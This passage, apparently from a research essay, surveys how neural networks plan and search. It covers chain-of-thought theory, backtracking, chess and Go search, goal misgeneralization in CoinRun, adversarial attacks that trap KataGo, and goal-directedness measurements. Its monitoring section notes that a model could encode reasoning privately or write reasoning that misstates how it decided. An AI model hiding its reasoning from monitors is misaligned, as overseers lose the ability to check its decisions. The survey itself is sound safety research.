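In the carrot poem, Claude prepared for a word seven words away. GPT-5.4 traced a chain of seven lookups, which is a different ability from preparing for a later word.

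Claude may have chosen "rabbit" in only a few sequential steps, going from the sound of "grab it" to words that rhyme and then to one that suits a carrot. It then wrote each word of the line with a new forward pass, and every pass could use the information stored at the line break. Many different lines can end in "rabbit", so an awkward early word doesn't necessarily prevent the rhyme. In a seven-step star graph, by contrast, the model has to finish all seven lookups before it answers, and only one answer is right. A model can therefore plan many words ahead with a fairly shallow computation, so the rhyme experiments don't contradict the low limits in the puzzles.

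Neither ability requires the model to compare predicted results. In the star graph, tracing the route back from the target leads to the first move without choosing among branches. With three or more branches, Xu and colleagues' small transformer seemed to work this way on the puzzles it solved, because its attention was concentrated on the links of the correct route. Saparov and colleagues' network comes closer to an exhaustive search, since it extends routes from every point at once. In the poem, Claude had two candidate words active, but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that it predicted the line each word would lead to and chose the better one.

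Hanna and Ameisen conclude that language models learn planning piecemeal. The Qwen models used different mechanisms for articles and for rhymes, much as Leela uses specialised heads for different kinds of chess line. They suggest that a model learns to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve its predictions. Standard training may also weaken the incentive to plan, because a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" when it learns to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning on its own text, the model has to continue from its mistake, so they expect this training to put more pressure on models to plan.

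## How chain-of-thought reasoning changes the trade-off

A language model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, and read it back as it continues. The number of serial steps then grows with the length of the text, so serial computation no longer has the fixed limit of a single forward pass. However, each further step requires another run of the whole network.

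### What extra passes add

Repeated squaring is a simple serial problem. In one example, we start with 2 and square repeatedly, keeping only the remainder on division by 101 after each squaring. This gives 2, 4, 16, 54, 88, 68, 79, 80, 37. A network could memorise a sequence this short. For a divisor hundreds of digits long whose factors are unknown, nobody knows a general method that avoids doing the squarings one after another.

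Suppose a network has enough layers for three squarings per pass. If it must answer in one pass, it can get no further than 54. If it can write down intermediate results, it writes 54, starts the next pass from there to reach 79, and reaches 37 in the third pass. It could do a thousand squarings in 334 passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on repeated squaring and two other problems that researchers believe to be serial. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out their steps, but without written steps they needed very many layers or failed.

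Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much expressive power a fixed-depth transformer gains from generating a given number of chain-of-thought tokens. In their results, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class of shallow circuits |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
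| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can compute |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The puzzle of the rearranged cups is an example, with one state for each arrangement. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately cannot simulate every such machine on inputs of every length, always determine whether a path of one-way links connects two points in a network, or solve every system of linear equations. The transformers that solved star graphs by joining short routes could find long routes, but their fixed number of layers limits the length of the routes they can find.

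The proof for polynomial time works by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one written token for each of the machine's steps. Li and colleagues similarly prove that T written tokens are enough to compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses a slightly idealised transformer. A polynomial number of steps can also require a great deal of text. A method that takes n³ steps on an input of 1,000 tokens has to write a billion tokens, which takes about 116 days at 100 tokens a second. Merrill and Sabharwal think so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

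He and colleagues measured how many instructions a network can track in a single pass on a version of the cup puzzle with 60 possible arrangements. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110. Other networks wrote down every arrangement. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler, accuracy fell to chance, because filler carries no result from one pass to the next.

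The networks also failed when He and colleagues trained them to write only some of the arrangements, even though one pass has enough depth to follow several instructions. The training probably caused this failure, since the networks that tracked 30 instructions in a pass had learned from the correct arrangement at every position.

Large models have trouble with the same puzzle even when they can write out their reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, given the instructions in words, was right 62 percent of the time with four instructions and 29 percent with eight. If each step succeeded independently, 62 percent over four steps would imply about 89 percent per step and 38 percent over eight steps, which is higher than the measured 29 percent. Written reasoning removes the limit on depth, but the model still has to carry out each step correctly.

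### Learned steps, written search and outside programs

When the model writes out the squarings, it takes one learned step after another without exploring alternatives. A long chain of thought can therefore involve no search, only a policy applied many times.

Text can also hold a real search. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 7 and the target 41, a model might write:

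1. 6 + 7 = 13, which leaves 3, 4 and 13.
2. 3 × 13 = 39, which leaves 4 and 39.
3. 39 + 4 = 43 and 39 − 4 = 35, so this line fails. Go back to the start.
4. 6 × 7 = 42, 4 − 3 = 1, and 42 − 1 = 41.

This meets the definition of explicit search, because the model generates candidates, checks each result against a stated target and chooses among them. Returning to an earlier point to try something else is called *backtracking*. With four numbers and four operations, there are 6 pairs to choose from at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the last, which makes (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 paths.

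An outside program can run the search instead. It keeps the list of open possibilities in its own memory and calls the model only to propose or judge a step. Keeping track of what has been tried then doesn't depend on the model, and the program's rules determine how thorough the search is.

Early work on written search trained small models on records of other programs' searches. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) turned Countdown searches into text, mistakes included, and trained a transformer on them from scratch. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), only 57 percent of the 500,000 example searches reached the target. Training on these searches still gave 25 percent higher accuracy than training on the best paths alone.

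Searchformer, the model in *Beyond A\** (2024), first learned to imitate the written steps of A\* search. Further training on shorter searches that still ended in an optimal plan replaced part of the search with learned judgement about where to look, until the model needed fewer search steps than the A\* program it had copied.

### Chess with the search outside or inside the model

The DeepMind study *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) compared search by an outside program with search that the model writes out as text. It used a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on written records of chess and other games. Given a position, the model lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names the best. It can also write out the position that a move leads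 to, so the search needs no separate chess program to apply the rules.

For external search, a Monte Carlo tree search called the model once per simulation.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | |
| 100 | 2,988 | 65 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 100 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 52 |

Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings are estimates. They anchored the scale to blitz ratings, and the versions that search are too slow to play blitz.

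Search helped more in Connect Four, where 100 simulations added 244 points. A short search can correct more when the policy is weaker, and the learned model was weaker in Connect Four. It scored only 98 points above a basic tree search that finishes games with random moves, whereas in chess it led that baseline by more than 1,300 points on the tournament's own scale.

For internal search, the researchers continued training the model on game trees written out as text with Stockfish's evaluations. The model then wrote its own tree and chose a move without an outside program. In one position it first preferred a pawn move, but after following its three best candidates a step further, it switched to a capture, the only winning move. It played better the more text it could write, up to a tree with four moves per position and two further levels, or about 20 extra positions (4 + 16). On a sample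 of 5,980 positions, it wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time.

A transformer can therefore learn to carry out a small tree search in text, and doing so improves its play. But the researchers designed the format and supplied trees made by an engine, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained in the ordinary way would learn to search like this.

### Backtracking or starting again

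A model with spare compute can also make several independent attempts and keep one that works. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared this method with backtracking at equal runtime compute. They trained one set of small models on complete searches with backtracking and another on correct solutions only. The solution-only models sampled several answers in parallel and counted as successful if any was right, which is reasonable for puzzles whose answers a program can check.

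Independent attempts won on Countdown, and backtracking won on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. A Countdown solution has three steps, so a fresh attempt succeeds 0.9³ = 73 percent of the time. A Sudoku grid with 20 cells filled in has 61 left, and a fresh attempt succeeds only 0.9⁶¹ = 0.16 percent of the time, or once in about 600 tries. Backtracking can keep the correct part of the grid and redo the rest. (Real errors are not independent, since one wrong digit often forces others.)

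On Countdown, the backtracking model had also copied the faults of its training searches. It generally made many mistakes on the same problems as the original search program, and making the model larger did not help. The solution-only model usually needed fewer than 10 attempts and improved with size. Long texts also require a lot of computation, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the attention computation grows with the square of the length.

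When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of the training searches, the model learned to do that step internally and nearly matched the solution-only model. Writing out every step had added text for work that a forward pass could do by itself.

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) trained models on examples with different numbers of backtracks before reinforcement learning and found a similar dependence on the task. The best number was zero for a set of simple pattern puzzles, one for Countdown and considerably more for Sudoku. On school mathematics problems, where no solver could supply a search tree, training on examples with one deliberate error and its correction raised a small model's accuracy from 20.78 to 25.74 percent.

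### What reasoning models do with their text

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering, mostly by rewarding correct answers. These chains contain many phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", but most of the text doesn't lead to a different answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three open models on five benchmarks. In 84 to 89 percent of cases, the model proposed only one distinct answer and stated it five to nine times on average before stopping. The researchers also found a direction in the activations that tracks confidence. Pushing the activations along this direction after the model proposed an answer eliminated about four repetitions and 1,323 tokens.

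These figures cover only proposed answers, so the models may still search among methods before proposing the first one. Several studies of that earlier stage found it disorderly. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) reports invalid steps, repeated exploration and conclusions that don't follow from the reasoning, and argues that the models wander through possible solutions. *LongReasonArena* (2025) tested the reasoning model QwQ on word-search puzzles, which require going back whenever a letter doesn't fit. QwQ's accuracy fell steadily as the words got longer. When it failed, it either left alternatives untried or kept rechecking the same reasoning.

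*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the search more directly. In the study, 27 language models played four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board where pieces can go on any empty square. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, another language model turned each text into a tree of the moves it mentioned. On average the trees reached 1.78 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and the deepest-searching model averaged 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead, but it inferred their search from their choices, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

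Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper moves affected the choice. Suppose move A scores 3 immediately but −2 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 1 both before and after the reply. A player who uses the later scores picks B, and a short-sighted player, who uses only the immediate scores, picks A. The short-sighted rule was the better predictor of every model's actual moves. In cases where the two rules disagreed and one of them matched the model's move, the short-sighted rule matched 1,236 times and the other rule 512 times.

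They also deleted parts of the reasoning in three models and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32 to 60 percent of cases. When they restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effect, the decision changed in less than 5 percent of cases, and restoring the deeper analysis had almost no further effect. This experiment may understate the value of looking ahead, because a paragraph that describes a move as "safe" could be based on deeper analysis elsewhere in the text, and that judgment remains after the analysis is deleted. The comparison of the two rules doesn't have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

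The same study also gives evidence that written search helps. Models that wrote larger trees won more games, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B played better at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, with the same parameters. The benefit came from considering more candidate moves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring distant positions may be sensible for a model that often predicts them wrongly.

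How well backtracking works also depends on the task and on when a model does it. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analysed 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 60 competition mathematics problems. Single corrections early in the text often went with success, while clusters of later reversals looked more like a sign of trouble. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), backtracking hurt on factual questions but helped on arithmetic with altered rules. Models were poor at distinguishing these two kinds of task, and changing a single opening word, such as "Okay" to "Let", could switch their style of reasoning.

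*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo their moves in a puzzle. On average, a third of their actions were undos. Some of the weaker models undid moves often and gained 1.1 to 2.7 percent in accuracy, while stronger models rarely did and lost 1.8 to 5.8 percent.

A more favourable result comes from models that reason in their activations instead of in written text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which option of a multiple-choice question such a model preferred at each internal step. In 32 percent of cases the model settled on one answer and later switched to another, and accuracy was 34 percent higher in those cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question's wording 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The model seems to have rejected superficially attractive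 answers for better ones. But it only had to choose from the short list of options in the question, which is easier than generating and organising possibilities.

Together, these studies show that reasoning models propose, check and revise solutions but seldom search thoroughly. Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models, because companies usually show only summaries of their strongest models' reasoning.

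### Longer reasoning or a larger model

Computation spent on reasoning could go into a larger model instead. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so an answer costs about

2 × N × T operations,

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, leaving out the extra cost of attention in long texts. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses as much computation as one with 70 billion that writes 1,000. The two purchases differ in kind. Ten times more text gives ten times as many serial passes, whereas a larger model mostly does more in parallel within each pass and has more room for what it learned in training.

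Tests by He and colleagues on a standard set of mathematics problems show that a larger model is a poor substitute for written reasoning on those problems. They used four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When filler replaced the reasoning, the models solved between 13 and 33 percent of the problems, with the largest model doing best. The written reasoning added 52 to 60 percentage points at every size. Even the smallest model must therefore have solved at least 65 percent (13 + 52) with its reasoning, about twice what the largest solved without it.

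That advantage required much more computation. One token from the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, takes about as much computation as 21 from the smallest, so if the smallest wrote 2,000 tokens, it used nearly 100 times as much as a one-token answer from the largest. The test also puts direct answers at a disadvantage, since developers had trained these models to reason first. A model trained to answer immediately might do better.

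Chess looks different in Schultz and colleagues' study, where the 1-billion-parameter version of the model was rated 2,820 and the 2.7-billion version 2,875 under the same scoring method. The larger model gained 55 points for 2.7 times the computation per call, although it had also trained for longer, whereas the first 100 simulations added 65 points for about 100 times the computation. Judging a chess position depends heavily on recognising patterns, which a larger network can do in one pass. As in Hex, training can replace much of the search.

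The developer's choice also depends on how the system will be used. A larger model takes more compute to train and to generate each token, even on easy questions. Longer reasoning adds compute only on the questions where it is used, but this helps only if the model can identify which questions need it, and the studies of backtracking suggest that models often can't.

### Turning reasoning back into a policy

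Written reasoning can become training data for a faster policy. In *distillation*, a developer lets a model reason at length about many problems, keeps the correct answers and trains a model to give them with less written reasoning or none. Like the AlphaZero loop, this uses computation during training to reduce the computation needed for each later answer.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without a separate step, by moving the work of sampling and checking into the policy during training. Qin and colleagues trained their solution-only Countdown model further by rewarding correct answers, and it then solved more than 40 percent of new puzzles on the first attempt. The earlier model could also solve all of those puzzles, but it needed up to 64 attempts.

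The training also made the model's answers so alike that it no longer gained much from parallel search with a large budget. The backtracking model, given the same training, found better ways to search and solved nearly 70 percent of the puzzles, compared with 57 percent for the program that produced its training data. Reward can thus strengthen either a policy that answers directly or one that searches, depending on what the model could already do.

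Distillation can't remove every kind of reasoning. If a network can do three squarings in a pass, training on finished answers won't let it do a thousand squarings of large numbers in one pass. Work by He and colleagues proves a general version of this. On a truly serial task, a model loses accuracy once its text is too short to hold the steps that depend on one another. Distillation can still remove repetition, false starts and steps that fit within a pass.

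Distillation can change how much of a task a model works out in text. A problem that takes a page of reasoning today may take one line after the next round of training, if its solution has regularities that a fixed number of layers can learn. The model may then use its written reasoning for harder problems. A reader could not tell from the later model's short answer alone whether search had ever played a part in producing it.

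### Reading a model's reasoning

If a task needs more serial steps than a forward pass allows, the intermediate results have to appear somewhere in the text. This gives people who monitor AI systems a reason to read it. But the theorems don't require the text to be truthful or even readable, and a model could in principle write the same results in a private code.

The models studied by He and colleagues did depend on what they wrote. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, because the model could still find the sentence with the answer, but shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' models wrote out lines of play several moves deep that had almost no effect on the move they chose, so a reader who relied on the text would have overestimated how far ahead they were planning.

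A model's written reasoning can also omit important computation. A distilled model may reach a conclusion in one pass that it once had to work out in writing, and a model that reasons in its activations may reverse its answer without writing anything about the change. Companies' summaries of written reasoning omit even more. *TsuGO* (2026), a study that reconstructs search trees from models' reasoning about the board game Go, treats such summaries as evidence of which moves a model considered, but not as a complete record of its computation.

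## Whether a policy that does not search can still pursue outcomes

Saying that a system has a goal can mean that the goal is the shortest accurate description of what the system does, or that the system represents the goal internally and searches for ways to reach it. The first can be true without the second, as with a policy distilled from a planner. Suppose a planning program works out the shortest route to the loading bay from every junction in a warehouse, and an engineer copies the first turn of each route into a table. A robot that follows the table will take the shortest route to the bay from any junction, and that description is enough to predict every turn it makes. But the robot only looks up turns that the planning program found earlier by searching.

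The description is so short partly because an observer who uses it to predict the robot's next turn also needs a map and has to find the shortest route.

### Goals as descriptions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the first claim exact with a method from Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a system takes through its surroundings. Either the system is an "agent" pursuing some reward function R, or it is a "device" following some fixed policy d. The two probabilities are

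p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over all R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over all d,

where η is the weight that each reward function or policy has before anyone sees the path. The system counts as goal-directed if the first probability is larger.

The negative logarithm of a path's probability under an explanation measures the length of the message needed to record the path, so comparing two explanations means comparing two description lengths. Langosco and colleagues calculated these lengths for four kinds of path in a small maze.

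| Path | Length as an agent | Length as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck after starting from a new place | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

Only the path that gets stuck is shorter to describe as a device's path than as an agent's. The calculation uses only the path, so the warehouse robot would also count as an agent. The first path is ambiguous in another way, because a system would take it whether it sought the goal, sought the usual place or had memorised a series of moves.

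### Three robots on a small grid

Experimenters can tell these possibilities apart by changing the goal, changing how the world works or blocking the usual route, then seeing whether behaviour adjusts without retraining. Psychologists change the goal when they spoil the food that a rat has learned to work for.

Consider a grid of nine squares, with columns a, b and c from left to right and rows 1, 2 and 3 from bottom to top. A robot starts at a2, and there is food at c1. Three robots have learned to reach it:

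- The *stored policy* is a table with one move for each square. Here the whole table amounts to "right if possible, otherwise down".
- The *stored values* are minus the number of steps from each square to the food, such as 0 at c1, −1 at b1 and −2 at a1. The robot checks where each move would take it and goes to the neighbouring square with the highest value, preferring right in a tie.
- The *planner* has a map and the location of the food, and searches for the shortest route.

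All three go from a2 to b2, c2 and c1. Now suppose the second and third robots receive correct information about any change to the walls or the controls, and the planner also learns where the food is.

| Change | Stored policy | Stored values | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Food in 3 moves | Food in 3 moves | Food in 3 moves |
| Square b2 blocked | Stuck at a2 | Food in 3 moves, along the bottom row | Food in 3 moves |
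| Squares b1 and b2 blocked | Stuck at a2 | Goes back and forth between a2 and a1 | Food in 5 moves, along the top row |
| "Up" and "down" controls reversed | Stuck at c3 | Food in 3 moves | Food in 3 moves |
| Food moved to a3 | Goes to c1 | Goes to c1 | Food in 1 move |

Getting round one blocked square is therefore weak evidence of planning, since the robot can do it with stored values and a single step of look-ahead. The longer detour is better evidence, because the robot first has to move away from the food. Failure is ambiguous too, because a planner with an outdated map would also walk into the wall.

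A stored policy can pass a test that changes the goal if its training included such changes. If food can be on any of nine squares, a table needs a move for each of the eight other squares for every food location, or 9 × 8 = 72 entries. If any of the 12 borders between neighbouring squares may also have a wall, there are 2¹² = 4,096 layouts, and the table grows to 294,912 entries, or about 590,000 bits at two bits per move. A neural network could generalise from a fraction of these cases. Experimenters therefore need to test changes that training did not cover, and even then a good result may come from generalisation instead of search.

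### When skill carries over and the goal does not

Langosco and colleagues used tests like these to demonstrate *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skill in new situations but acts as though it had a different goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually skipped it and ran skilfully to the end. Going right had earned full reward in training, just as the rule "right if possible, otherwise down" had on the grid.

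Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained where keys were scarce, and when keys later became plentiful, they went out of their way to collect more than they could use.

The CoinRun agent has separate policy and value outputs. The value output was highest at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place where its value output was highest. The same training had produced a policy that goes right and a value output that peaks at the wall, and neither favoured the coin. A search guided by those values would probably have stopped at the wall.

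The agents in these experiments were ordinary feedforward networks trained with model-free methods. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization doesn't require a learned optimizer, and they didn't test whether their agents had one. The experiments show that an agent in new surroundings can act as if it is pursuing the wrong goal, but they don't show whether the agent represents that goal.

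Whether a policy searches affects how much harm a wrong goal can do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a faulty idea of what is rewarding. A more accurate model of the world would make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. On the grid, a planner still heading for c1 after the food had moved would get there around any obstacle that left a route open, whereas the stored policy would stop at the first blocked square.

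Later work looked for a training objective that prevents the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the smallest worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the agent's reward. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is away from the end in 1 percent of levels. An agent that always misses it there loses only 0.1 points on average, so training that gets close to the best average might leave the fault in place. The agent's regret in those levels, however, is the full 10 points. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it minimises worst-case expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory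 describes.

### How far search protected Go programs

If a learned policy fails in unfamiliar situations, adding search might correct it. The Go program KataGo, which follows the AlphaZero design, allows a direct test because users can choose how many positions it searches before each move. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs to find KataGo's weaknesses. The attackers play poorly in general and lose to human amateurs.

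One attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's policy alone by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, its value output estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a second attacker. This attacker leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

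| KataGo's search per move | Games the second attacker won |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

A visit is roughly one simulation of the tree search. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, in which KataGo played without the rule about passing. That rule made little difference against this attacker. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

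A Go expert on the team also picked ten positions that were KataGo's last chance to win in games it had lost to an earlier version of this attacker. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a wrong move in all ten. It found a correct move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits. The attacker had trained against opponents with more and more search, and it learned to set traps that take longer to close. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake against the high-search version of KataGo, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games.

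Search probably helps so slowly because the tree search uses the same network to propose moves and evaluate positions. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, the search reveals the error only when its simulations reach the capture, and it rarely explores the saving move if the policy gives that move a low probability.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested Go programs whose training included games or positions from earlier attacks. These programs defended well against the attacks they had seen, but new attackers beat them. More search helped much more against some attackers than others. One attacker's success fell from 81 percent when the defender searched 512 visits to 4 percent at 4,096. Two others still won 56 and 42 percent of games against differently trained versions of KataGo searching 65,536 visits. A transformer-based Go program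 that the team built also lost 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, so KataGo's type of network was not the cause of the vulnerability.

KataGo's value output gave a high probability of winning, so it lost these games because it misjudged the board, not because it was pursuing something other than a win. An explicit search for winning moves can therefore fail repeatedly in the same kind of position when the learned judgements it relies on are wrong. The policy without search was the easiest to beat, so search did give some protection, but it required much more computation.

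### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A language model's failure to reach a goal is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (attainable score − random score).

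The attainable score is what the model would get if it fully used its abilities, which the researchers estimated from separate, simpler tasks. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking imprecise measurements. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's measuring skill should allow 18, and it builds 17, then its goal-directedness is 2/3.

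Most of the eight models in the study scored below 1. Many took several measurements when estimating a block's height was the whole task, but took fewer when it was one step in building a tower. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the researchers excluded models that reason at length because these often made up the environment's responses. The results may therefore have little bearing on current systems. The formula also doesn't depend on how a model chooses its actions, so a lookup table that always built the best tower its measurements allowed would score 1.

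*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures consistency instead, by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's errors are all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and include variance if its answers change between attempts. The paper associates errors dominated by bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and errors dominated by variance with something more like an industrial accident. In its synthetic test, variance came to dominate as models grew. But consistency is a property of behaviour. The CoinRun agent reliably runs past the coin, so its errors would be mostly bias whether or not it represents a goal.

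Behaviour can also hide what a network has computed. In Leela, for example, the middle layers favoured a winning chess move that the late layers displaced. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore combined behavioural tests with probes. They asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cross grids of up to 15 × 15 squares, writing out its reasoning before each move. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves in those grids were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

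The probes decoded a rough map of the grid from the activations, with about 70 percent of squares correct. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the wrong moves were probably right on the decoded map by chance, since two of the four possible moves often shorten the route in an open grid.

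After the model wrote out its reasoning, another probe predicted its next move correctly 66 percent of the time. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. This suggests the activations contain some information about a short plan. The evidence that the model uses its map is weaker, because patching changed its moves only when the researchers altered all the layers at once. Any planning the model did may also have taken place partly in the written reasoning.

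### Whether amortized systems are safer

Millidge argues that amortized systems are probably safer than direct optimizers because they stay closer to their past behaviour. If harmful solutions have almost no probability in an amortized system's training data, more computing power should make the system safer by helping it match the distribution of that data more accurately. The main danger is then misgeneralization.

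He also expects developers to be able, at least in theory, to use the regular way networks improve with size and data to predict how an amortized system will behave in unfamiliar situations. A reader of his post doubted this, because those regularities describe performance on familiar kinds of data and nobody can list every unfamiliar kind. KataGo supports the doubt, since its play improved far beyond human level but still had weaknesses that an amateur could avoid. CoinRun exposes another gap in the argument, because its agent missed the coin by staying very close to its past behaviour of running right.

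One critic replied that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. A ruthless planner's choices also form a distribution, and an accurate copy of them would be about as dangerous as the planner. So amortization is not safe in itself, but this doesn't refute Millidge's claim about a system trained on harmless data. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. The real book isn't in the data, so a perfect model of today's text would write what people today might guess such a book contains. The distribution a system learns therefore limits what it produces.

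Another reader pointed out that the data may itself come from optimization. With vast computing power, developers would probably generate far more experience for a reinforcement learning agent, which could find harmful actions that earn high reward as it explores. The policy would then learn those actions, and removing them from the data might be as hard as keeping a direct optimizer from finding them. KataGo's policy, for example, learned from data produced by search. This reply is strong for systems trained by self-play or on reward, because past behaviour is then no guide to safety until someone has checked it, but weaker for systems that learn from carefully selected human examples.

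People can also wrap a search around a finished policy. Suppose a policy proposes a certain harmful plan once in 10,000 attempts, and a scoring program rates that plan above all the others. On its own, the policy produces the plan 0.01 percent of the time. A program that generates 1,000 proposals and keeps the one with the highest score produces it

1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 9.5 percent

of the time, and with 10,000 proposals the figure is 63 percent. The policy hasn't changed, but its record of safe behaviour no longer predicts what the whole system will do. This reply doesn't show that the policy is dangerous alone. It does mean that its safety depends on how people use it, which developers can't control once they have released the parameters.

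Millidge's claim still applies, but only when people use a policy without added search, in conditions similar to its training, and with data whose contents they know.

### Runtime cost and the simplicity of goals

Those who expect training to produce a search for outcomes argue that a goal plus a general search is the most compact way to do well on varied tasks. On the grid, this depends on how much the layout varies during training. If the food is always at c1, the rule "right if possible, otherwise down" is shorter than any planner and takes less computation, so there is no reason to expect training to produce a goal. If the food can be on any square and walls on any border, training could well produce a search. A planner is then probably far shorter than the 590,000-bit table, and it takes little computation because no shortest route on nine squares takes more than eight moves.

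The planner's program is hardly any longer on a 15 × 15 grid, but a winding route can take up to 224 moves. A forward pass that extends the route by one move per layer would run out of layers. Joining short routes into longer ones could cover that distance in about eight rounds (2⁸ = 256), but the star-graph experiments suggest that networks learn such methods only from suitable training data. The best solution that fits might then be a learned policy that heads in roughly the right direction and recognises common dead ends, even though "takes the shortest route to the food" would be the shortest description of ideal behaviour.

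An outcome goal can be the simplest description of good behaviour without being the simplest solution for training to find. The description leaves out the computation needed to turn the goal into actions, which a network has to complete within its fixed number of layers. If that computation is short, the argument that training favours outcome goals because they are compact still mostly holds. But if it is too long to fit, the same argument implies that training will favour the most compact procedure that does fit, which may be a set of learned rules or a partial search.

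Representing a goal takes much less compute at runtime than searching for ways to reach it. The location of the food on the small grid takes four bits, and a network can use it as an input to learned rules without comparing any routes. Limited compute therefore gives little reason to expect systems without goals, and more reason to expect systems that pursue goals by incomplete methods. Such systems may fail when something blocks the usual route, and they may pursue the same goals more effectively if someone adds a search.
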